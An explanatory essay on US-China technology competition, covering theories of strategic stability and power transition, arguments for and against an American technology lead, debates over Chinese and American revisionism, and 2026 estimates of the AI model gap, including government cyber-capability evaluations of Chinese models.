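# US-China Technology Competition and Global Stability

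## What do "stability" and "balance of power" mean?

The United States and China are competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips, biotechnology and other technologies with military and economic uses. Does an American lead help prevent war between the great powers, so that China's catching up makes war more likely? Or is the lead, or the effort to keep it, itself a danger?

People on both sides of this dispute say they want "stability" and a "balance of power", but they often mean different things by these words. It therefore helps to define the terms before considering the arguments.

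### Strategic stability

The term "strategic stability" comes from the Cold War. Historians disagree about who had the idea first, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), a set of essays on the economist Thomas Schelling, but it is most closely associated with Schelling. In *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, the historian Benjamin Wilson (2019) summarizes the core idea as the claim that the United States and the Soviet Union would be less likely to fight a nuclear war if they protected their weapons for use in retaliation.

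In the narrow, nuclear sense, strategic stability is a condition in which neither side has an incentive to strike first. Suppose a surprise attack could destroy all of one side's missiles on the ground. In a crisis, the other side would have a reason to strike, and the side with the exposed missiles would have a reason to fire them before losing them. Making the missiles safe from such an attack removes both reasons.

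Washington and Moscow stated this officially in the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990), which *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) describes as their first agreed use of the term. They pledged to work on "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike", to favour weapons likely to survive an attack, and to reduce the concentration of warheads on each missile or bomber. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because one or two incoming warheads can destroy all ten.

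Christopher Ford (2020), in *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, uses the term more broadly. Ford, then a senior State Department official for arms control, compares strategic stability to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in game theory in which no player can do better by changing course alone. For example, when all drivers keep to the right, no single driver gains by switching to the left. Ford considers the great powers to be in a comparable position when none of them expects that using direct armed force against another would leave it better off than a continued standoff. He first set out this definition in *Anything But Simple* (2013), a book chapter. He later remarked that the book seemed to contain as many definitions of strategic stability as it had authors.

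If American and Chinese forces fought over Taiwan with ships, aircraft and conventional missiles, stability in Ford's sense would have failed, but stability in the narrow sense would hold as long as neither government had a reason to use a nuclear weapon first. The wider sense is needed to discuss the dispute over technology, because in the narrow sense a lead in AI or chips matters only if it affects nuclear forces. Ford can treat the whole contest over militarily useful technology as a question of strategic stability.

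Even in the wider sense, stability is not the same as peace, and Ford calls it a descriptive term, good or bad depending on the circumstances. Powers that dare not fight each other directly may fight elsewhere or through others. The American and Soviet alliances kept a steady front line in Central Europe while they backed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and many smaller wars. Korea is a weaker example than Vietnam because American and Chinese troops fought each other there, at a time when China did not yet have nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, exchanged air strikes in February 2019. A nuclear standoff may even encourage such clashes, because a government that trusts its rival not to escalate can feel free to provoke it.

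A status quo power is broadly content with the international order, while a revisionist power wants to change it. Ford also worries that a revisionist power may dislike stability but still use it as protection for years while it builds the strength to mount a challenge later.

### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Deterrence is much of what keeps a great power from expecting to gain by using force. An opponent holds back because it expects to lose more by attacking than it could win. China may be an example. The United States has not attacked China since the first Chinese nuclear test in 1964, and Ford counts this as successful deterrence, to the extent that such an attack was ever a real danger. When no attack comes, it is hard to tell whether the threat of retaliation prevented one or nobody was planning one.

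Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A country can have this capability with fewer weapons than its rival. Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), counted only five to seven Chinese missiles that could hit almost any American target, and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. They were immobile and used liquid fuel, which made them vulnerable to counterforce, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. But an American president could not be certain of destroying every one, and a few surviving missiles might destroy Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego. Waltz therefore thought that China could easily reach nuclear parity with the United States, if it had not done so already, even though the American arsenal was many times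 larger.

Chinese leaders have not been content with so few. Ford reports that by 2020 the US Defense Department expected the Chinese warhead stockpile to at least double over the following decade. A second strike also requires leaders to be able to reach their launch crews. Ford thinks that sufficiently effective cyber, space and precision conventional attacks on those communications could make even the largest arsenal much less valuable. Technological competition can therefore affect stability in the narrow sense as well.

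Extended deterrence is a promise to defend allies, meant to stop others from attacking them. Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on such a promise from the United States. The main weakness of the promise is that it may not be believed. Waltz recalls that as Soviet strength grew, Western Europeans began to wonder whether Washington would use nuclear weapons to defend them if doing so put American cities at risk. Japan had similar doubts in the 1970s, when President Jimmy Carter moved to reduce American troops in South Korea. An ally with such doubts may look for other protection. According to Waltz, Japanese officials have indicated that Japan would build its own nuclear weapons if it could no longer rely on the American guarantee.

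Arming to deter can create a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a war. Waltz saw this happening in East Asia at the end of the 1990s. China was making modest improvements to inferior forces, which Americans and Japanese saw as a future threat. Japan improved its ability to move troops and equipment by air and sea, and the United States raised its support for forces in South Korea. Both steps then worried China.

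### Two meanings of "balance"

"Balance of power" can mean a roughly even distribution of power between rivals, which scholars call parity. It can also mean a force that checks an aggressor, as when an alliance "balances" a strong neighbour. That force may well have clear superiority, which scholars call preponderance. Power is then balanced in the second sense but not in the first.

Waltz noted that Americans describe their forces in East Asia as a way to keep a balance of power there. He found it understandable that the Chinese see this as a plan to prolong American dominance, since no such balance exists in the region. Both sides are using "balance" in an accepted sense. America's superior power provides a balance if the word means whatever stops China from dominating its neighbours, but prevents one if it means an even distribution of power, which China's growth makes closer.

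The same confusion affects arguments about technology. "America's lead preserves the balance of power" is a contradiction if "balance" means equality, but it makes sense if "balance" means a check on an aggressor. Anyone who uses the phrase in the second sense has already judged China to be the aggressor. That judgement may be correct, but it needs its own evidence.

Balancing is also distinct from the balance of power it may produce. *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of scholarship, distinguishes theories of balancing from theories of power balances, and both from balance-of-power theory proper. States can arm and form alliances against a stronger rival for decades without catching up. Differences in economic growth can also even out power without anyone intending it. Waltz expected China to become a great power "even without trying very hard" so long as it stayed united and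 competently governed.

### Four theories of a narrowing lead

Scholars of international relations have at least four theories about what happens when a leading state's advantage shrinks, and all of them concern power in general. A technological lead, meaning an advantage in inventing, producing or using an important technology, matters in these theories only to the extent that it becomes military or economic power. That may not happen, because a rival can produce a country's invention more cheaply or use it better.

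Waltz's version of balance-of-power theory starts from anarchy, the absence of any government above states. Because nobody guarantees its safety, a weaker state has reason to fear a much stronger one, even one that behaves well now, since that may change. Weaker states therefore build up their own strength or join with others, as they did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Dominant states also tend to weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. Waltz therefore expected the American lead to narrow, and he thought that trying to hold on to dominance was the surest way to undermine it.

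The narrowing may not be peaceful. The coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler restored a balance by fighting enormous wars. Waltz was more hopeful about Asia because nuclear weapons make their owners cautious in a crisis, a reason separate from the balance itself. States also may not settle for equality. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), John Mearsheimer reasons that they will aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, since an edge improves their chances of survival, but finds nothing in Waltz to suggest that war is a smart way to get it. If both Washington and Beijing want an edge, parity will satisfy neither. Waltz conceded that the theory cannot be used to predict when a balance will return. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* finds that evidence against the theory is mounting, even on a generous definition of balancing.

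Hegemonic stability theory leads to a gloomier forecast. In a 1973 book on the Great Depression, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy broke down between the wars partly because it had no leader with a dominant economy. Such a leader, or hegemon, contributes more than its share to things that benefit everyone, such as a stable currency. The political scientist Robert Gilpin extended the argument to politics and war. In his account, a hegemon emerges from a great war and sets the rules of a new order, as the United States did after 1945 with the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and its alliances. Over time, he argued, the costs of leadership outgrow the benefits and other states catch up, until a dissatisfied one starts a new great war.

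Robert Keohane, another political scientist, answered in 1984 that cooperation can outlast the hegemon. States that deal with each other repeatedly and can check on each other's conduct have their own reasons to maintain the rules. Kindleberger's "stability" was mainly that of the world economy. Gilpin added the claim that a hegemon prevents wars between great powers, which evidence about trade and currencies does not by itself show.

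A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, which appeared in a 1958 textbook, contradicts the idea that equality is safe. Organski held that an even distribution of political, economic and military strength makes war more likely, and that peace is safest when the contented states are clearly ahead. In his theory, the weaker side attacks as it catches up, but only if it is dissatisfied with the international order, since a contented power has little reason to fight over it. A forecast for the United States and China therefore requires judging what China wants as well as measuring the gap in power. Scholars dispute whether history supports Organski, partly because nearly all the cases they have studied are European ones from after 1820.

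The bargaining model of war starts from a different puzzle. War is costly for both sides, so both governments would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting produces. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that most theories of war don't address this puzzle. They explain why fighting might look attractive, but not what prevented a deal that both sides would have preferred. Fearon found two convincing obstacles to such a deal between rational governments.

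One is private information. A government knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rival does not, and it has reason to exaggerate them to get better terms, so the rival cannot take its claims at face value. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders thought Japan was much weaker than Russia and refused to make concessions. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own untested army had improved. Almost all historians who have studied the case closely agree that Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Russia had no reason to trust Japan's claims about its strength, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by revealing its war plans. Weapons that work only while they stay secret, including many cyber weapons, present the same problem.

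The other obstacle is that some promises cannot be binding, because no court can make a state keep its word. A bargain that suits both sides today may fail because one of them will be strong enough to demand more later. This is how Fearon explains preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to become weaker relative to its rival. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders saw Russian military power rising and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, with grave consequences for Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but everyone could see that it would be tempted to break the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that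 it caused the First World War by itself.

Some disputes, such as who takes a throne, look impossible to divide, which might also seem to prevent a deal. Fearon doubted this, because governments can usually even out the terms with money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these disputes, too, are really problems of unenforceable promises. Fearon also found the security dilemma inadequate as an explanation of war. It may well explain arms races, but something else must still have kept the two sides from reaching a bargain.

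If Fearon is right, no particular distribution of power is dangerous in itself, because under either parity or preponderance there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The danger depends on how large a shift in power governments expect, relative to the losses a war would bring. Fearon assumes that each state acts as a single rational person. He grants that real leaders can be irrational, or can leave the suffering to their soldiers and citizens, but his model excludes such cases.

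The four theories disagree about who would be likelier to start a war, as well as about how dangerous a narrowing lead is.

| Theory | When the leader's advantage narrows | Likelier attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power: Waltz | A normal return to balance, with tensions that nuclear weapons help to contain | No general answer |
| Hegemonic stability: Kindleberger, Gilpin | Economic cooperation and common rules weaken; for Gilpin, a great war may follow | For Gilpin, a dissatisfied rising state |
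| Power transition: Organski | War becomes more likely if the challenger is dissatisfied | The rising challenger |
| Bargaining model: Fearon | War becomes more likely if the expected shift is large relative to the cost of fighting | The declining state in a preventive war; either side where private information is the cause |

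## Why might an American technology lead help keep the peace?

Organski thought peace was most secure when satisfied states were clearly ahead of dissatisfied ones. Some American strategists apply similar reasoning to technology. Matthew Kroenig's *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) gives the fullest version of this argument.

Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, was answering analysts who feared that new weapons would undermine nuclear deterrence no matter who owned them. They worried that cyberattacks combined with hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, might destroy most of a rival's nuclear forces. New missile defences, perhaps using lasers, might then stop the few missiles the rival fired back. This would give both sides a reason to shoot first in a crisis, so some of these analysts wanted nuclear-armed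 states to give up certain military uses of the new technologies and limit their spread.

Kroenig finds this fear too simple. He argues that a government in a crisis has choices other than launching its missiles or losing them, and that starting a nuclear war is the riskiest choice. His main objection is that the analysts treat states as interchangeable "black boxes". In his view, technology rarely changes what a government wants, so the effect of a new weapon depends on which state gets it.

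### The argument in five steps

Ford argues along similar lines, and so does Jake Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser. None of the three sets out the whole argument in this form, but together their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The United States is a status quo power, so it would use a military advantage to protect the existing order and not to attack another great power.
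2. China is a revisionist power, so it would use a military advantage to change that order, by force if it expected to succeed.
3. A lead in technology becomes a lead in military power.
4. American military superiority deters China from attacking Taiwan or an American ally.
5. If the United States loses its lead, China will be tempted to attack. Washington would probably join the war, which could then turn nuclear.

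Kroenig makes the same argument about Russia. He uses "lead" mainly to mean an advantage in using new technology, which goes to the first country to turn that technology into weapons and work out how to fight with them.

Kroenig also describes how an attack might unfold. A country could use 3D printing to make masses of cheap drones and AI to direct them in swarms. It would first attack its enemy's computers and satellites, then seize territory and defend it with autonomous mines and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Strategists call such a quick seizure a *fait accompli*, because the victim's allies arrive to find it already done. If China did this to an American ally, the United States could fight a nuclear-armed rival to win the territory back, or accept the loss and leave its other allies wondering whether it would defend them. Kroenig thinks any president would feel great pressure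 to fight.

From there the war might escalate. China has a formal policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but Chinese experts have acknowledged in unofficial talks that it might do so in a narrow range of cases. The United States has said that it could answer a limited nuclear attack with low-yield nuclear weapons. Even without a real advantage, China's leaders could start such a war if they mistakenly believed they would win.

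If Kroenig is right, a weapon that poses no threat to nuclear missiles can still endanger strategic stability by shifting the military balance around Taiwan. He therefore wants the leading democracies to invest more in new technology, deny it to China and Russia, and negotiate arms control mainly to preserve the present distribution of power. Beijing seems to have little reason to sign an agreement with that aim. Kroenig's theory also implies that the danger already existed when he wrote, since he thought Russia and especially China might be ahead in some fields, and China had tested more hypersonic weapons than any other country.

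Ford reaches a similar conclusion from his broad definition of strategic stability, since new technology can lead a great power to expect to gain from using force. He therefore considers technology controls at least as important in the long run as traditional arms control. He argues that treaties control technology poorly because goods such as AI software have both civilian and military uses. A ban would cover too much or too little, and nobody could verify it.

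Ford believes that Chinese planners have drawn a lesson from their own history. The Qing dynasty rose to power partly by mastering gunpowder and cannon, but industrial Britain later overpowered it and forced unequal treaties on China. Ford thinks Beijing now hopes to play Britain's part, with the United States in the place of the Qing. As evidence he points to Military-Civil Fusion, a Chinese strategy for removing the barriers between civilian and military technology. He fears that a bigger nuclear arsenal, combined with advanced conventional weapons, would give China a "hunting license" to coerce its neighbours without much fear of a response. But he admits that any account of how new technologies will affect nuclear deterrence is still speculative.

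Sullivan offers the most recent policy version, organized around four kinds of "high ground", or lasting structural advantage:

- an industrial base that can produce advanced technology in quantity as well as invent it
- armed forces that adapt fast enough to deter a major war, above all over Taiwan
- a worldwide digital order built on American technology and democratic standards
- a floor under relations with China, with enough cooperation to prevent a race to the bottom

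Sullivan's idea of a lead is broader than Kroenig's. He argues that American leaders concentrated on inventing things first and assumed that wealth and military strength would follow. China concentrated on production and on controlling goods that other countries cannot do without, such as processed rare earths. It now makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Sullivan wants the United States to lead in the invention, production and use of computing, biotechnology and clean energy technologies, and to keep tight export controls on the most advanced chips.

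### How a lead could deter war

A lead could deter China most directly by convincing its leaders that an attack would fail. A military analyst interviewed by Stanford APARC, Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, said during Biden's presidency that the Chinese already assumed the United States would fight for Taiwan and wanted to know whether they could win anyway. If that is right, visible American military strength in the region adds much more to deterrence than declarations of support for Taiwan. Sullivan would supply that strength with large numbers of cheap drones, uncrewed boats and sensors, alongside long-range precision missiles. This requires a lead in production. It is a separate question whether the United States has one, or could turn its other technological advantages into such forces.

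Superior American forces could also reassure allies. Kroenig credits American guarantees with persuading allies not to build nuclear weapons. Allies can more easily believe these guarantees if the United States could keep them without losing a conventional war or resorting to nuclear weapons. But a guarantee also depends on the will to keep it, which better technology does not ensure. Stephen Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, describes how President Donald Trump has raised doubts about whether he would honour alliance commitments and used those doubts to extract economic concessions. Trump has suggested that the United States might leave NATO or refuse to help defend Taiwan. Such remarks can revive the old Japanese and European doubts about American protection, however good American weapons are.

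A third mechanism comes from Fearon's bargaining model, in which uncertainty about strength can cause war. Kroenig infers that a plainly superior side faces less risk of war, because the weaker side knows it would lose and therefore settles. He cites statistical research in support, though scholars dispute the historical record.

A technology lead makes the outcome of a war obvious only if the rival can see the lead and believes it would matter. New technologies make both conditions harder to meet. Both sides can count warships, but neither can easily judge how well the other's AI would perform in battle, and Kroenig himself says that the effect of these technologies on warfare is still uncertain. Secret cyber weapons are even harder to judge. Chinese leaders might therefore underestimate a real American advantage.

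Setting standards is less directly related to war. Sullivan argues that authoritarian governments will have less opportunity to spy on or coerce other countries if those countries build their networks on American chips, cloud services and technical rules. He also wants the United States to lead in writing standard pre-release tests for AI systems and common safeguards for synthetic biology. Such measures could prevent accidents and reduce China's influence over smaller countries, but they would not stop an invasion of Taiwan.

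Sullivan warns that building up military power could make war more likely unless Beijing and Washington talk often and in depth, especially about Taiwan. He also expects greater technological capacity to give the United States more leverage in negotiations about shared risks. In 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not show that an American lead brought about the agreement.

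### Is China a revisionist power?

Kroenig's case for an American lead begins with China's territorial claims. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. It also has disputes with India over their land border, Japan over the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, and several countries over the South China Sea. For decades its leaders followed Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide their capabilities and bide their time, but Xi has abandoned that approach. Ford adds that China has built up its nuclear arsenal even though the United States has cut its own by at least two thirds since 1992.

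Kroenig cites the Cold War as evidence that revisionist powers are the ones that cause crises. In the International Crisis Behavior Project's data set, Moscow started 13 of the 17 crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. These included crises over Berlin and Cuba.

The count supports his claim that it matters who holds a weapon, since the two sides had similar weapons for much of the period but did not start crises equally often. It is weaker evidence on whether a lead deters. Moscow started the Berlin crisis of 1948 when it had no nuclear weapons, and the Cuban crisis of 1962 when the American arsenal was far larger than its own. American superiority did not prevent these crises, though it may have helped keep them from becoming wars. The count also depends on how researchers decide who started a crisis, since Soviet leaders could say that their missiles in Cuba were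 a response to American missiles in Turkey. Soviet behaviour is also only indirect evidence about China.

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) concludes that China is a status quo power rather than a revisionist one, and is more concerned with the stability of its regime than with the outside world. The paper analyses 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, looking at how Chinese leaders use phrases such as "struggle" and "no intention to replace the United States". It finds that China cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and that most of these concerns date back at least to the Qing dynasty.

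Official statements are weak evidence of intentions, because a government planning to dominate its region is unlikely to announce it. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter essay defending the study, answers that Beijing teaches the same peaceful message to its own schoolchildren and party members, which would make it hard to contradict later. A reader of the essay replied that imperial Japan also spoke of "co-prosperity" and resistance to Western imperialism. The reader suspected that Chinese rhetoric would sound much the same whether or not China had secret ambitions.

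Scholars raised further objections in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), *Correspondence*, a set of letters to the journal that published the study. One objection is that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has taken greater risks as it has grown stronger, as its clashes with neighbours show. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that searching for the words "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it criticises Washington. The objection about risk weakens the study's conclusion more, because a country with old and limited aims can still become more dangerous as it gains the means to achieve them, as Kroenig expects.

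In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, Scobell and He (2026) call the challenge from China "very real" but describe its leaders as inward-looking and mostly reactive. They argue that Beijing acts out of fear that the United States wants to break up China and end Communist Party rule. In a 2024 Tsinghua University survey, 87.5 percent of Chinese respondents said that America's goal was to contain their country's development.

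The American and Chinese governments each think the other is changing the status quo over Taiwan. Scobell and He report that Beijing sees Washington as tacitly supporting independence and reviving its old military alliance with the island. An $11 billion American arms package, announced in December 2025, strengthened that impression. Washington sees the same weapons as a way to preserve the status quo by making an invasion harder. If Chinese leaders sincerely believe that the United States is tacitly supporting independence, American steps to deter them may also convince them that time is running out for peaceful unification.

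Part of the disagreement arises because a state can accept some features of the international order and oppose others. China supports some sets of international rules, opposes others and partly supports still others, as Johnston, in *China in a World of Orders*, argues. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, separate two things that a state might want to change, which gives four types:

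| | Content with the distribution of military power | Wants to change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Content with the rules and institutions** | Status quo | Positionalist |
| **Wants to change the rules and institutions** | Reformist | Revolutionary |

China clearly wants a larger share of military power. If it mostly accepts the rules of the international order, it is a positionalist state, while Ford's description would make it a revolutionary one. The Loop's *China may be challenging the US-led international order* compares China between 1989 and 2019 with Japan between 1926 and 1941. Japan pursued radical change, while China looked more like an "incremental" revisionist that still benefited from much of the existing order. The comparison doesn't cover China's military growth since 2019.

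A state can also pursue revisionist aims without war. Stanford APARC's *Problems with Revisionism* summarizes the work of the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, who points out that Chinese control of more of the South China Sea would harm American interests even if China gained it without force. Better American weapons might not prevent China from gaining control this way.

The argument for an American lead assumes that Chinese leaders would be willing to attack Taiwan, or an American ally, if they expected to win with acceptable losses, even if they accept much of the existing international order. There is fair evidence of this for Taiwan, because Beijing openly reserves the right to use force. Stanford APARC's *The Taiwan Temptation* argues that China could soon use it, but notes the doubters' reply that Xi has set no public deadline and that China has lived with the island's separate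 government for decades.

There is much less evidence that China would attack Japan or the Philippines in the same way. An issue brief from the Atlantic Council (2021), the think tank where Kroenig also worked, found "remarkably limited evidence" for the general assumption that aggressive revisionist states make a stable world of several great powers impossible. If that assumption is wrong, an American technology lead could still help prevent a war over Taiwan, but losing the lead would be less likely to set off a wider campaign of conquest.

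### Is the United States still a status quo power?

Kroenig calls the United States a status quo power because it and its allies built much of the present order after 1945 and have benefited from it. After the Cold War, he writes, they used their military superiority against terrorists and hostile regional states, but did not attack nuclear-armed great powers or those powers' allies.

Scholars questioned the label well before Trump's second term, and some called the United States revisionist because of its 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations* (Chan, Hu and He, 2019) compared American and Chinese policy statements, participation in international institutions and votes at the United Nations. Its results contradicted the usual assumption that the rising state wants change and the leading state defends the order. According to the political science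 blog Duck of Minerva, the finding gives the United States "some very revisionist coloring", at least compared with China. But voting and joining institutions measure diplomacy, and a government with a good record on both can still use force when it sees a chance to win.

American actions in 2026 are harder to reconcile with the label of status quo defender. On 3 January, American forces struck Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The UN Secretary-General condemned the operation as a violation of the UN Charter, according to researcher Sophie Wushuang Yi's article *Questioning the Question* (Fulcrum, 2026). That same month, Trump demanded negotiations to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. He ruled out taking it by force, but only after Danish military intelligence had warned, as Walt reports, that the United States no longer excluded using force even against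 allies. Yi argues that the familiar picture of China as a rising revisionist and the United States as the leading defender of the status quo no longer fits, though she does not think China is innocent.

The United States then went to war with Iran. Two weeks into the campaign, *War in the Middle East* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026) described the war as disruptive, out of Washington's control, and a test of the order the United States had led since 1945. A ceasefire failed, and in July *The US is striking Iran again* (Yeung and Lendon, 2026) reported that each side claimed to have hit dozens of targets within 48 hours. The conflict was still unresolved in November, when Trump called American forces "locked and loaded" (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. keeping Iran war at "status quo"*).

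The administration has also renounced the role that Kroenig assigns to the United States. Its National Security Strategy of November 2025, quoted in American Affairs, declares that the days of America "propping up the entire world order like Atlas" are over. Robert Kagan (2026), in *America vs. the World*, concludes that the United States will now use the power that upheld this order to destroy it. Walt makes the less sweeping claim that the United States is a "predatory hegemon", a dominant state that tries to get the better of its allies as well as its rivals. That looks closest to what Cooley and colleagues call a reformist power, which wants to keep its military superiority but change the rules.

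Kroenig could reply that none of this contradicts his main claim, which concerns attacks on nuclear-armed great powers. In his article, he allowed for American force against "regional revisionist powers such as Iran and North Korea". He found it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new technological advantage to attack Russia or China, and it has attacked neither. Ford's definition of strategic stability also covers only direct force between great powers, so a war on Iran can leave strategic stability intact.

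The views of some of Trump's critics support this reply. The historian Hal Brands, quoted in Michigan Public's *As Trump dismantles the existing world order* (2026), said before the Iran war that Trump was very good at "beating up on weaker states" but far less effective at coercing Russia and China. Walt also thinks Trump cannot bully great powers in the same way.

But this difference in treatment suggests that Washington leaves Russia and China alone at least partly because they are strong. If fear of retaliation explains American restraint, satisfaction with the existing order explains less of it, and the same fear can also restrain Beijing. From 1945 to 1949, the United States alone had nuclear weapons and did not attack the Soviet Union, which is some evidence that more than fear held it back. But the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe.

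The reply also compares unlike cases. The war that Kroenig fears would begin with a Chinese attack on an American ally or partner, so the American equivalent is an attack on a partner of China or Russia. Venezuela and Iran had close ties to Moscow and Beijing, although no treaty obliged Russia or China to fight for them. The United States has so far shown restraint towards China itself. But when Chinese leaders decide how much to fear an American lead, they can also consider what the United States did to countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

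## How large is the American lead, and does it bring military advantage?

The case for an American lead assumes that the United States has one and can turn it into military strength. At the end of 2026, American companies have the best AI models and most of the world's computing power for AI. But a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of their most advanced chips, and Chinese companies make most of the world's batteries and process most of its rare earths. Both countries' armed forces are still learning to use the technology that civilian industry offers.

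### The gap in AI models

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI models in months. They take the best Chinese model, find the American model that did about as well on the same tests, and count the time between the two release dates.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has explained its method in some detail. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) found a gap of about eight months. It adapted item response theory, a technique from educational testing, by treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

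pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. These covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model came out roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

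The measured size of the American lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro matched American models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included some that are not public so that developers could not easily train a model on the questions. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

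Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent. A small percentage gap can understate the difference in ability, because two models that both answer nearly every question correctly will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but on rewriting software in another programming language they scored 44 and 78 percent.

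In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. After the release, some analysts concluded that the gap had almost closed. Shen wrote in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that the model had cut the American lead to "a matter of weeks". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that it had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months.

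A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published much less flattering results. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

- In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.
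- In the second, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

These results cover only hacking, and the governments called them preliminary and did not use them to estimate the gap in months. The "six months" often cited alongside the assessment is an interpretation by Chris McGuire, a CFR researcher, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). McGuire puts China six to eight months behind overall. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the gap was at least four months and most likely six.

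The result of a comparison also depends on its timing, because a Chinese model looks closest to the frontier in the weeks after its release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

A longer record is therefore more useful than any single launch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. An American model has led that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. These figures cover models released through the end of 2025. If Kimi K3 was about six months behind, China was keeping pace with American progress in 2026 but had not caught up.

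There is some evidence that the gap in cyber skills is narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. The two open models it tested, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind, while open models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

At a Harvard forum in October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead at "six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). This was a rounded judgement, not a new measurement, but it fits the other estimates.

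| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Two Chinese open models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber only | No figure; about 6 months in McGuire's reading |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best models on a general index | 7 months on average |
| Zvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3, general judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
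| Sullivan, October 2026 | Frontier AI, general judgement | About 6 months |

All the tests in the table compare models that the public can use. Companies on either side may be holding back stronger models, in which case the real gap is different. A one-month lead may also mean more than it used to. Mowshowitz thought the gap had shrunk in months but added that "the months are denser now", because models improve faster.

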